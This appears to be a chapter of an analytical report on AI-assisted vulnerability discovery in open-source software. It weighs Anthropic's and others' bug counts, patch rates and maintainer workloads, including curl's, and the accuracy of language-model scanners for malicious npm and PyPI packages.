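Another drawback of testing a model on old flaws is that it may have read about them in training. Ben Asher and colleagues, at Anthropic, worried about this when Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a high share of past vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. They then had it search the current version, where nobody could have reported the flaws before.

Over two weeks in early 2026, Anthropic's model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, the first after 20 minutes. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla had asked for every crash in bulk, including ones that might not affect security, so the other 90 reports were not necessarily false. At that time the model was much better at finding flaws than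 at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts it produced only two working exploits, in a test environment without some of the browser's usual protections.

A stronger model soon dwarfed this result. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had identified. ("Zero-day" here means a flaw unknown to the software's makers.)

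Other organizations report similar volumes. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. One partner, Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. Microsoft used MDASH to find 16 of the Windows flaws fixed in its May 2026 security update. Anthropic also reports that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

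These counts establish that defenders can now find many serious flaws that years of fuzzing and expert review had missed, but not that they find most of them. Opus 4.6, which scanned Firefox first, found only 22 of the 293 vulnerabilities that the two models found there, or under 8%. The two searches may have differed in effort and in the parts of the browser they covered, so the figures don't reliably compare the models. Still, it would have been badly wrong to conclude from the first scan that Firefox had few vulnerabilities left.

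### How many findings are real

A tool that reports many flaws can waste maintainers' time if most of the reports are wrong. The largest body of evidence on accuracy comes from Anthropic's scans of open-source software. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, a true positive rate of 94.2%.

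The rate measures the share of findings that are real flaws, which is a looser standard than usefulness. A finding counts as a true positive even if someone else has already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, for example, nothing outside the program can normally reach the faulty code. The firms also accept some false findings and reject some real ones. Anthropic calls the rate only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable.

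A real flaw may also be less serious than the model estimates. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

Applying the 94.2% to the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed would be a mistake, because the reviewed findings are not a random sample. Anthropic sends the firms those it considers severe first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it, so some may rest on much thinner evidence than the ones the firms saw. If the reviewed rate held, about 29,800 of the unreviewed candidates would be real; if only half were real, there would be about 15,800. Nothing published so far shows which figure is closer.

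Several candidates can also describe the same flaw. In its November update, Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates of its other findings.

In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw MDASH findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Many of the findings left out may have been genuine but minor or repeated, so the ratio isn't an error rate. It does show that a raw count is a poor measure of how many problems a maintainer has to fix.

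Anthropic dropped the human check for OSS Scanner, its free service for maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. To see how reliable unchecked reports would be, penetration testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version, across 48 projects. Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

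By the dashboard's definition, 96 of the 97 findings (99%) would count as true positives, but only 85 (88%) would have given a maintainer a new flaw worth reporting. Even if the testers chose the 97 at random, the true false-alarm rate could be about 5%, because the sample is small. It also covers only findings that the model rated as severe, and Pogorelec notes Anthropic's warning that reports can overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong.

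This is still a large change from 2025, when maintainers complained about plausible but nonsensical reports from language models. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Anthropic that early AI reports had been "appalling" but that recent ones, including raw model output, were as good as human reports and sometimes better.

### Schneier's doubts about the data

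The cryptographer Bruce Schneier accepted the Firefox result, and in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) he calls 271 an extraordinary number. But in June, after Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing, he wrote in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there is "something fishy about the data". Maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, Anthropic was withholding the details, and in his view Mythos was not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

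Anthropic has since partly addressed the complaint about secrecy by publishing the details of each finding once its disclosure window closes. By November, its dashboard listed flaws in Linux, PostgreSQL, LibreOffice and many other projects. A dozen were in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and one of those could have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. Maintainers and outside bodies had issued 733 identifiers for the findings, so anyone can compare the public ones with the projects' own records.

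For flaws that are still secret, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the full description. Changing even one character would give a different hash, so once the details come out, readers can confirm that Anthropic hasn't rewritten them. They can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is real. In November the ledger had only 7,349 entries, for findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. Outsiders still have no way to check the other 30,000 or so candidates.

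The complaint that few reported flaws get patched has held up better. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws on May 22, or 6%. By November there were 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. Outside firms have confirmed many of the flaws, so the low patch rate isn't good evidence that they are imaginary, but it does mean that most of the reports have not yet helped users.

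The dashboard doesn't show whether Mythos beats other models, because it combines findings from all of Anthropic's models and includes none from competitors' models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored little more than a point apart on CyberGym, which gives Schneier's view some support, but scores on that benchmark are too close to the maximum to separate strong models well. In Firefox, Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities and an earlier Anthropic model found 22, but that comparison doesn't include competitors' models either.

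### Whether flaws run out

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, thinks AI shifts the balance toward defenders. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, he calls the defects "finite" and expects defenders to be able to find them all. Mozilla adds that it has seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. If that remains true, AI is finding the same flaws that the best attackers have been exploiting, but much faster.

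The most suggestive evidence for a limited stock of flaws is that people keep finding the same ones. Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux maintainer quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), says reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day in early 2026. He says most are now correct, and that two different people now report the same bug every day, which had never happened before. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication". According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, bugs found with AI often reach the list from several researchers on the same day.

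Ecologists use overlap of this kind to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning works for flaws. If one team finds n₁ of them, another finds n₂, and m are the same, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 100 flaws, and the teams have found 80 of them. A larger overlap suggests that fewer flaws remain.

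The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two people running similar models on the same code break both assumptions. If the program contains 300 flaws but both tools can detect only the same 100, the formula will estimate a total of 100. Same-day duplicates seem to fit this case better than one where few flaws remain, since they suggest that many people are pointing the same tools at the same code. The next model may then find a new set of flaws, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox after Opus 4.6. Better evidence that flaws are running out would be a series of stronger models finding fewer and fewer in the same code.

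Duplicate bug reports also suggest that a defender's head start can be very short. Torvalds argues in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". If two honest researchers can find a flaw on the same day, so can an attacker with a comparable model. Users therefore benefit most when defenders find flaws before the code is in use.

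The other reason to doubt that flaws will run out is that developers add new ones as they change a program. OSS Scanner rescans its projects partly to look for these. Suppose a project's developers introduce 40 exploitable flaws a year. A scanner that catches 90% of them before release still lets four through each year, and these accumulate unless later scans catch them. But defenders only need to remove flaws faster than new ones arrive, as Garfinkel and Dafoe argued.

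In the AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed. Of these, 15 were in challenges where the systems had to examine a recent change instead of a whole codebase. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the change narrowing down where the flaw could be. Maintainers who scan each change before merging it get the same hint before any user has installed the code.

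## From a reported flaw to an installed fix

Scanning each change before merging it protects users only from new flaws. Most of the flaws AI tools have found so far are in software that people already run, and those people are no safer until someone fixes the code and they install the fix. In the N-flaw model, f is the share of the defender's finds that end in an installed fix. When f is one half or less, every improvement that both sides share favors the attacker. The published counts for AI findings are mostly below one half, though many of the reports are too recent to judge.

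### Who does the work

Anthropic normally passes a candidate flaw to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainer. According to Anthropic's dashboard, this human review limits the pace of the whole program. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November 2, 2026, but only 1,862 of them had reached maintainers this way. Other people had already reported some of the rest, and Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report many flaws it knows to be real. It sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because a project had asked for everything.

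Maintainers do most of the work from there. Under the disclosure policy of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, someone on the security team first replies to the finder. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg explains in *The pressure* that the team then has to verify the claim, decide how serious it is, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and write an advisory for users, all while corresponding with the finder. The patch usually waits for the next release, which Stenberg notes is never more than 56 days away because curl normally makes one every eight weeks.

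Many users stay on an older version because a newer one might break something. They need a backport, a copy of the fix adapted to their version. For one low-severity flaw that curl announced on October 14, 2026, curl's *vuln 8.8.0* lists four repaired releases, each for a different range of versions. The patch gap then lasts until companies that use the library have updated their own products and customers have installed the updates.

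### Reported, acknowledged and patched

Anthropic publishes running counts for its reports to open-source projects. Coopersmith recorded the May figures, and Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, recorded a later set in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
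| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Early September | about 2,300 | 421 | 18% |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

(The September count of reports comes from Anthropic's ledger, and the other figures from its dashboard.)

The number of projects receiving reports from Anthropic rose from 281 in May to 680 in November. By then maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, or 71%, so they are at least reading most of them.

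The share of reported flaws that had been patched fell between September and November, even though maintainers fixed another 208, because Anthropic sent reports much faster than before. If the September ledger was up to date, more than half of the reports in the November total were under ten weeks old, still within the 90 days that Anthropic then gave maintainers to patch.

The older reports give a better idea of what to expect. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of that batch in more than five months. The true share is probably lower because some patches must be for later reports, although removing duplicates from the May batch would raise it.

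Maintainers patched roughly 20 to 25 flaws a week both before and after the September count, while new reports rose from about 50 a week to around 300. Patches lag behind reports, so the patching rate may still rise. But so far this looks like Faghani's model, where findings arrive faster than staff can repair them and the backlog grows.

Some unpatched reports don't need a patch, either because the maintainer judged the flaw harmless or because the report was wrong, which Anthropic warns is possible for the 3,225 that nobody outside the company checked. The fix rate for real flaws is therefore higher than 12%. However, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project releases a fix, and cautions that many users may not have installed it. The model's f counts only installed fixes, so it must be lower than the share patched.

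### VulnCheck's criticism

Garrity's next VulnCheck update, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compares 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and their exploitation. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checked the update's figures against Anthropic's and suggested that this commercial interest explains the sharp tone but does not make the numbers wrong.

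Anthropic's ledger lists 217 entries as "fixed", while its dashboard counts 629 reported flaws that maintainers have patched. Anthropic often withholds the details of a finding for some weeks after a patch, which probably explains why the other 412 aren't yet marked as fixed in the ledger. Garrity's count of only 15 new fixes since September is correct for the ledger, but the dashboard total rose by 208 over the same period. The dashboard total is the better guide to how much maintainers have repaired.

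Dividing by all 37,966 findings is also misleading, because most of them are unchecked candidates that no maintainer has seen. Maintainers have patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported, which is twenty times the share that VulnCheck's comparison implies but still low.

VulnCheck interprets the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic waits to report them, but Anthropic defines these duplicates as repeats of its own findings. The September ledger does provide some evidence for Garrity's concern, since it included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The repeats did burden maintainers, though. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers by October 8. In November Anthropic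 counted only 3,225, after removing duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn, but maintainers had already received the removed reports.

Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to answer. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers who trust the model's rating will drop other work for flaws that could have waited.

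VulnCheck also tracked 442 CVEs that it attributes to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only two. One was a critical flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let people without an account read the database. Garrity takes the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, which is the purpose of reporting them privately. Telling these explanations apart would require the exploitation rate for similar flaws that other people found. Cornelißen notes that the 0.5% leaves out flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own products and patched quietly.

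### What happened at curl

Stenberg estimates that curl has thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. From 2019 the project paid people who found vulnerabilities, spending over $100,000 on 87 confirmed ones. In the early years, more than 15% of submissions described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in plausible nonsense from language models, some of which took a long time to disprove. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send such reports.

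Within weeks the reports improved. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, the share of reports confirmed rose back to about 15 or 16%, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. But the volume rose too, and by late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024.

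The team's workload did not fall as the reports improved. The team can close a false report after disproving it, but a real one needs a patch, an advisory and a release. Stenberg was spending almost every day on security reports.

In May the curl team received the results of a scan with Claude Mythos Preview. As Stenberg reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the scan covered 178,000 lines of code and produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, few of them false alarms.

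Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing. That is a fair reading of the result, but curl was a hard test for a new model because, over the previous eight to ten months, the project had merged between two and three hundred fixes for problems that other AI tools had found. Stenberg also wrote that all modern models are good at this work, and that projects that don't use them give attackers time to find the flaws first.

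The reports kept coming, and on June 12 Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that eighteen confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. The maintainers then took July off from security work, a break that Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Anyone without a paid support contract who found a flaw that month had to wait until August 3 to report it. The project also delayed its next release by two weeks. Stenberg acknowledged that attackers would probably not take the month off.

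On September 15, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw found with OSS Scanner that Stenberg ranks among the worst in curl in a long time. The flaw could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading a file to it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six, and shipped the fix on October 14, 29 days after the report. The flaw was a memory error, and the Mythos scan in May had found no memory-error vulnerabilities. Either that scan missed it or curl's developers introduced it later. Either way, one disappointing scan was weak evidence that little remained to find.

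Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and it handles only high and critical ones in private. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and the posts around it, Stenberg describes maintainers close to the limit of what they can manage. Over the last few years, more than 90% of submissions turned out to be below high severity, so the change opens most of the work to outside help. It also lets attackers learn about flaws before a release fixes them, which Stenberg calls unfortunate but sees no way to avoid. For these less severe flaws, curl has moved closer to the worst case of the N-flaw model, in which attackers learn of everything the defender finds.

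Ten days later, an automated email from OSS Scanner arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not even bugs. The last was exactly backwards: curl's code was right, and the suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about. (VulnCheck's figures for the same batch, six confirmed and 19 rejected out of 34, date from before the team had finished.)

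Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described something worth fixing, but only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standards. The project had recently raised those standards, partly because models keep generating combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. A true positive for Anthropic can therefore be a minor bug to the people who have to fix it. Eleven of the 41 were still open when Stenberg wrote about them, and the project may leave the program if the findings remain this trivial.

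curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, and it repairs what it confirms. It can do so partly because paying customers let some of its developers work on it full time. A project that depends on one volunteer's evenings could not have rushed out a release in the same way, and many such projects face the same influx. In an informal poll by Stenberg, maintainers of dozens of large projects, including Linux, Firefox and Django, reported the same trend. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, adds that researchers are using GitHub's private reporting channel on a record scale.

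### Sending fewer reports

Finders can do some of the work themselves. Aisle, a company whose AI tools found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, also wrote several dozen changes to the project's code. Stenberg praises the arrangement without reservation.

GitHub and Microsoft tried something similar in the pilot that Wolf and Cochran announced, which reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports. The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 describes the process in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific solution before anyone contacted the maintainers. This took about two days per project.

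By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. An ImageMagick maintainer said that understanding an ordinary security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before repair could begin, and that the checked reports were much quicker to deal with.

The pilot's 56% and Anthropic's 12% measure different things. According to its dashboard, Anthropic counts flaws for which maintainers have released a fix. By that standard the pilot's figure is 14%. The pilot's six projects also receive money from a GitHub security fund, so they may have more time for repairs than most of the 680 projects on Anthropic's list. The pilot does show that maintainers will act on most reports of this quality. A maintainer of Netty said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended entirely on how much time maintainers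 had.

A much smaller effort supports the same conclusion. Cornelißen runs an AI-assisted search that has reported 120 findings, each with a reproducible proof, to 15 projects. He says the projects have fixed 80% of them. He has an interest in the result, and most maintainers can handle an average of eight reports per project.

Checking by hand takes a lot of labor, but perhaps not a prohibitive amount. At two days a project, one person would need between five and six years to check Anthropic's 680 projects. If all seven researchers worked full time on each project, the total would be closer to 40 person-years. A company that can scan hundreds of projects could supply either amount of labor.

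OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others have also pledged $12.5 million to two Linux Foundation security programs, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. Anthropic announced a further $35 million fund in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Whether this money raises the fix rate will depend on how much of it pays for maintainers' time, since more scanning would only lengthen the queue of unfixed flaws.

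### Patches written by AI

If models could repair flaws as well as they find them, maintainers' time would matter less. Many AI reports now include a suggested patch, but Stenberg wrote in May that these patches were usually not a complete fix. A few of the patches that came with OSS Scanner's reports in November were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often somebody had to study the report and write the repair.

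The clearest error rates still come from Zhang and colleagues, who found after the AI Cyber Challenge that roughly four in ten patches from two basic agents passed every automatic check but were wrong. Newer models probably do better, but a maintainer still can't merge a patch just because the tests pass.

An incomplete patch can be worse than a late one. Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl announces a batch of vulnerabilities and fixes, many researchers feed them to their models to look for similar mistakes nearby or for something the fix missed. Attackers can do the same, and they can learn from an incomplete fix where to look while users believe the problem is solved.

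Even a perfect patch would save only part of the work. Someone still has to decide whether the report describes a vulnerability, find out which versions it affects, write the advisory and make the release. curl's maintainers require a human to approve everything they merge, because they will have to maintain that code for decades. AI-written patches could help a good deal with ordinary bugs, such as the 36 in November's batch, where a mistake would matter less.

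### After the patch

Silvanovich thinks models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. That fits what Stenberg sees after each curl release, although the people he describes are researchers who report what they find.

Defenders are much slower. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the financial company Moody's that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. VulnCheck's two exploited flaws are too few to give a typical time from disclosure to exploitation, but in 2021, before attackers had today's AI models, they were trying to exploit Log4Shell on a large scale within five days of its publication.

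Suppose attackers need five days to exploit a newly published flaw and users need 90 days to install the fix. Users are then exposed for 85 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to zero, the exposure grows to 90 days, an increase of 6%. Halving the time users take would reduce the exposure far more than slowing attackers down by a few days. When installation is this slow, faster exploit development has less effect on how long users are exposed than on how many flaws are exploited, because attackers who once had time to study only the most promising patches can now study nearly all of them.

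Sometimes users can't install the fix because no release contains it. In the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), the Orca Security researcher describes well-known projects that fixed a vulnerability in the main copy of their code but never added the fix to the latest release. Attackers can learn of the flaw from the public fix, while users who have installed every update remain exposed.

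Nisimi found that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Backporting is largely manual, because only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams tend to put new features first. Some projects had set up labels or automatic tools for backporting but didn't use them, or the tools failed. Nisimi says that scans have found thousands of missing backports. That count can't be converted to a rate without the number of fixes examined, and it doesn't show how many of the missing backports an attacker could exploit. But Bressers notes that this kind of search used to be very hard and is now very easy, which is true for both attackers and defenders.

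Because fixes are not always backported, the count of 629 patched flaws may also include some whose fixes ordinary users can't install yet. Anthropic's dashboard refers to fixes that maintainers have released, but under the company's glossary a flaw counts as patched if a patch "has landed" since the report. That could include repairs made only in the main copy of the code.

Users sometimes cannot install a fix even after it has been released. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large US power company whose scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's library, with several publicly known vulnerabilities, in the Windows system folder. The company asked the curl project to update it. The project had fixed those flaws in its own releases but does not control copies that other software makers install, so Stenberg had to say no.

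## AI vetting of packages

A registry can delete a malicious package, or a company can refuse to download it, and anyone who hasn't yet installed it is safe. Defense therefore depends mostly on detecting the package before people install it, without the patches and backports that slow the response to vulnerabilities. Detection is hard because registries receive far more legitimate packages than malicious ones.

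### What a vetting system examines

Suppose the volunteer's logging library has a new release. A vetting system downloads it from the registry, because the published package may contain code that the repository doesn't. The system can search the code for risky operations, such as reading stored passwords or opening network connections. It can also install the package in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and record what happens. Test installation is especially useful for npm packages, because npm automatically runs any installation scripts with the user's full privileges. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) cites a finding that only 2.2% of npm packages have such scripts, so a logging library that adds one in a new release deserves a closer look.

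Comparing a release with the previous one narrows the search to what has changed. A new publisher account, a name one letter away from a popular package, and a release that skipped the project's usual steps are also grounds for suspicion.

None of this evidence settles whether a package is malicious, because legitimate packages often do the same things. Guo and colleagues call this the gap between capability and intent. Conventional scanners deal with this gap by applying rules or learning statistical patterns from earlier malware.

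A language model can instead read the code and judge whether its behavior fits the package's stated purpose. A logging library, for example, has no obvious need to read a browser's saved passwords. IntelGuard, a research tool, retrieves relevant precedents from a knowledge base built from more than 8,000 reports on past attacks, then prompts the model to judge whether the package is malicious.

*Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) reports that IntelGuard splits each package into slices and rejects the whole package if the model finds any slice malicious. This rule is sensible because one malicious file is enough to do harm, but each additional slice is another chance for a false alarm. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless slices, and its errors were independent, the tool would reject about 40% of harmless packages with 50 slices.

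Running a large model over every file in a registry is also expensive. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes a tool that preprocesses source code before the model reads it, partly to cut this cost. The *MOLOT System Card* (2026) describes using a language model to label examples, then training a much cheaper model on them to make the decisions.

A registry can block a package for everyone, but npm does not require a scan before publication, so a malicious package is usually available until somebody notices it. Security companies watch the registries and report what they find. They can't remove a package themselves, but some sell package firewalls that stop their customers from downloading it. Developers can also "pin" a package by telling the package manager to install one exact version and ignore newer ones.

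Deleting a package from the registry doesn't delete the copies on mirrors, which are servers that copy a registry's contents. Guo and colleagues used mirrors to recover 4,547 malicious versions that npm no longer offered.

### How many malicious packages there are

The security company JFrog identified more than 171,000 unique malicious npm packages in 2025, up 451% from 2024, as Underhill (2026) reports in *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026*. That implies about 31,000 in 2024. npm hosts about 3.57 million packages in total.

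*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) gives much lower figures for PyPI. In June 2026, a public collection held just over 10,000 malicious Python packages, and PyPI had 717,280 packages in total. From these counts, the paper estimates about 73 legitimate packages for each malicious one. This ratio compares an accumulated collection of malware with everything on PyPI, so it doesn't show what share of new releases is malicious.

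An attacker can publish the same code under thousands of names, which could count as thousands of packages or as one campaign. Underhill's article doesn't separate spam from serious attacks or give the number of campaigns behind the 171,000 packages. The JFrog figure therefore doesn't show that npm is 17 times as dangerous as PyPI, or that npm users were over five times as likely to suffer an attack in 2025 as in 2024.

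Cleaning up a list of malicious packages can shrink it by about a third. Guo and colleagues started with 9,551 records of malicious npm versions and removed 262 duplicates and 1,502 harmless placeholders that npm had put in place of deleted packages. Three experts reviewed the rest, and the team dropped another 1,367 because at least two experts did not agree that the code did anything malicious. That left 6,420 versions of 4,286 packages.

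For its evaluation, *CASHEWS* started with 7,262 confirmed malicious packages. It kept only those with the harmful code in a JavaScript file, then removed duplicates from the same campaign, which left 2,442 malicious files.

Download counts are a better guide to harm than any of these totals, because thousands of spam packages that nobody installs do less damage than one tampered release of a popular package. Ryan and colleagues cite an estimate that the compromise of LiteLLM, a popular Python package, affected 40,000 downloads in March 2026.

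### How accurate the tools are

A scanner's recall is the share of malicious packages it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged packages that are malicious. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is high only if both are high.

Guo and colleagues ran 11 tools on their 6,420 malicious versions and on 7,288 popular legitimate packages. IntelGuard, which uses a language model, did best, with 98.24% precision, 93.82% recall and an F1 of 95.98%. GuardDog, which doesn't use one, came close with an F1 of 93.32%. Its rules check whether sensitive data can reach an operation that might send it elsewhere. These results suggest that adding a language model helps, but that a tool can achieve most of the same accuracy without one.

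The comparison may slightly overstate GuardDog's performance. The three experts used GuardDog and another rule-based scanner to find the suspicious parts of each package, and judged only those parts. If both scanners flagged the wrong parts, the experts could have discarded a malicious package that GuardDog would have missed.

How developers use a model can matter more than whether they use one. SocketAI, another tool in the comparison, prompts a model in three rounds, with instructions to challenge its own conclusions. In its developers' test on 5,115 npm packages, it had 99% precision and an F1 of 97%, which implies recall of about 95%. When Guo and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on the same model as IntelGuard, its recall was only about 45%. They attribute this to SocketAI having the model judge the code alone, without retrieved precedents. The rebuilt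 version may also differ from the original in ways that lowered its score. Either way, a tool's score on its developers' own data is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

Ryan and colleagues found even larger swings when they tested 13 language models on Python packages with different prompts and settings. The models rarely missed malicious packages, but in 51% of the configurations most of the packages they flagged were harmless. When the researchers kept the same prompting strategy but changed the setting that controls randomness, Qwen-3 Coder went from an F1 of 0 to a perfect 1. Giving models a few worked examples produced the worst results, with an average F1 of 0.23, although the *MOLOT System Card* cites earlier work in which the same approach reached 97% accuracy.

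OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect, with an average F1 of 0.99, but the detection test used only 10 malicious and 93 legitimate packages. A tool that catches 75% of malicious packages would catch all 10 about one time in 18. The legitimate packages were also short, at 260 lines or fewer, so the test can't show whether a model would do well on a large package. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and current models may do better.

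Some evidence that a package is malicious lies outside its code. A model can't tell that a package's name imitates a popular one unless it knows which packages are popular. Ryan and colleagues found that models missed about 75% of such imitations when asked to list the signs of malice. Guo and colleagues calculate that tools that analyze only code can't detect 21% of the malware in their collection, because the attack is elsewhere, such as in the package's configuration file. The *CASHEWS* test excludes such packages.

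### Whether the models had seen the answers

Most of these tests use malware from public collections, so a model may have read about the packages during training. *MalTotal* (2026) checked for this by comparing how DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o did on packages released before May 2024 and on packages released after the models. Precision and recall were slightly higher on the older packages, either because the models had memorized some of them or because the older malware was easier to recognize. The difference was small enough that memorization probably doesn't explain most of the models' success.

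A tool that looks up past attacks may also have the test cases in its knowledge base. IntelGuard's developers excluded from their own tests any package they had used to build its knowledge base. Guo and colleagues took many of their malicious packages from public security advisories, which may describe the same attacks as the reports in that knowledge base. Any overlap could explain some of IntelGuard's lead over GuardDog. Looking up known attacks is useful in practice because attackers reuse code, but it helps less against a new kind of attack.

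### False alarms across a whole registry

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious packages are rare. In a hypothetical example, a registry receives 50,000 releases a day, 50 of them malicious. Its scanner catches 95% of the malicious releases and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. On an average day it flags 47.5 malicious releases and 499.5 legitimate ones, so fewer than 9% of its 547 alarms are correct.

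In a test with 1,000 malicious and 1,000 legitimate packages, the same scanner would flag 950 malicious packages and 10 legitimate ones, for a precision of 99%. Guo and colleagues used a fairly even mix, and *CASHEWS* used an exactly even one, so their precision figures are a poor guide to the precision a registry would get.

The false-alarm rate carries over better. IntelGuard's scores imply about 108 false alarms among the 7,288 legitimate packages, or 1.5%. At that rate, only about 6% of alarms in the invented registry would be for malicious releases. The real share could be higher, because popular packages tend to be large and varied and trigger more false alarms than typical ones.

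Reducing false alarms improves precision quickly, even if the scanner catches no more malware:

| Legitimate releases wrongly flagged | Total flagged per day | Share of flagged releases that are malicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 547 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 97 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 52 | 90% |

A registry that automatically blocked everything flagged at the 1% rate would hold up about 500 legitimate releases a day, including some urgent security fixes. Having people check each alarm before blocking a release would take more than 90 hours of work a day at ten minutes per alarm, and malicious releases would stay available until someone reviewed them.

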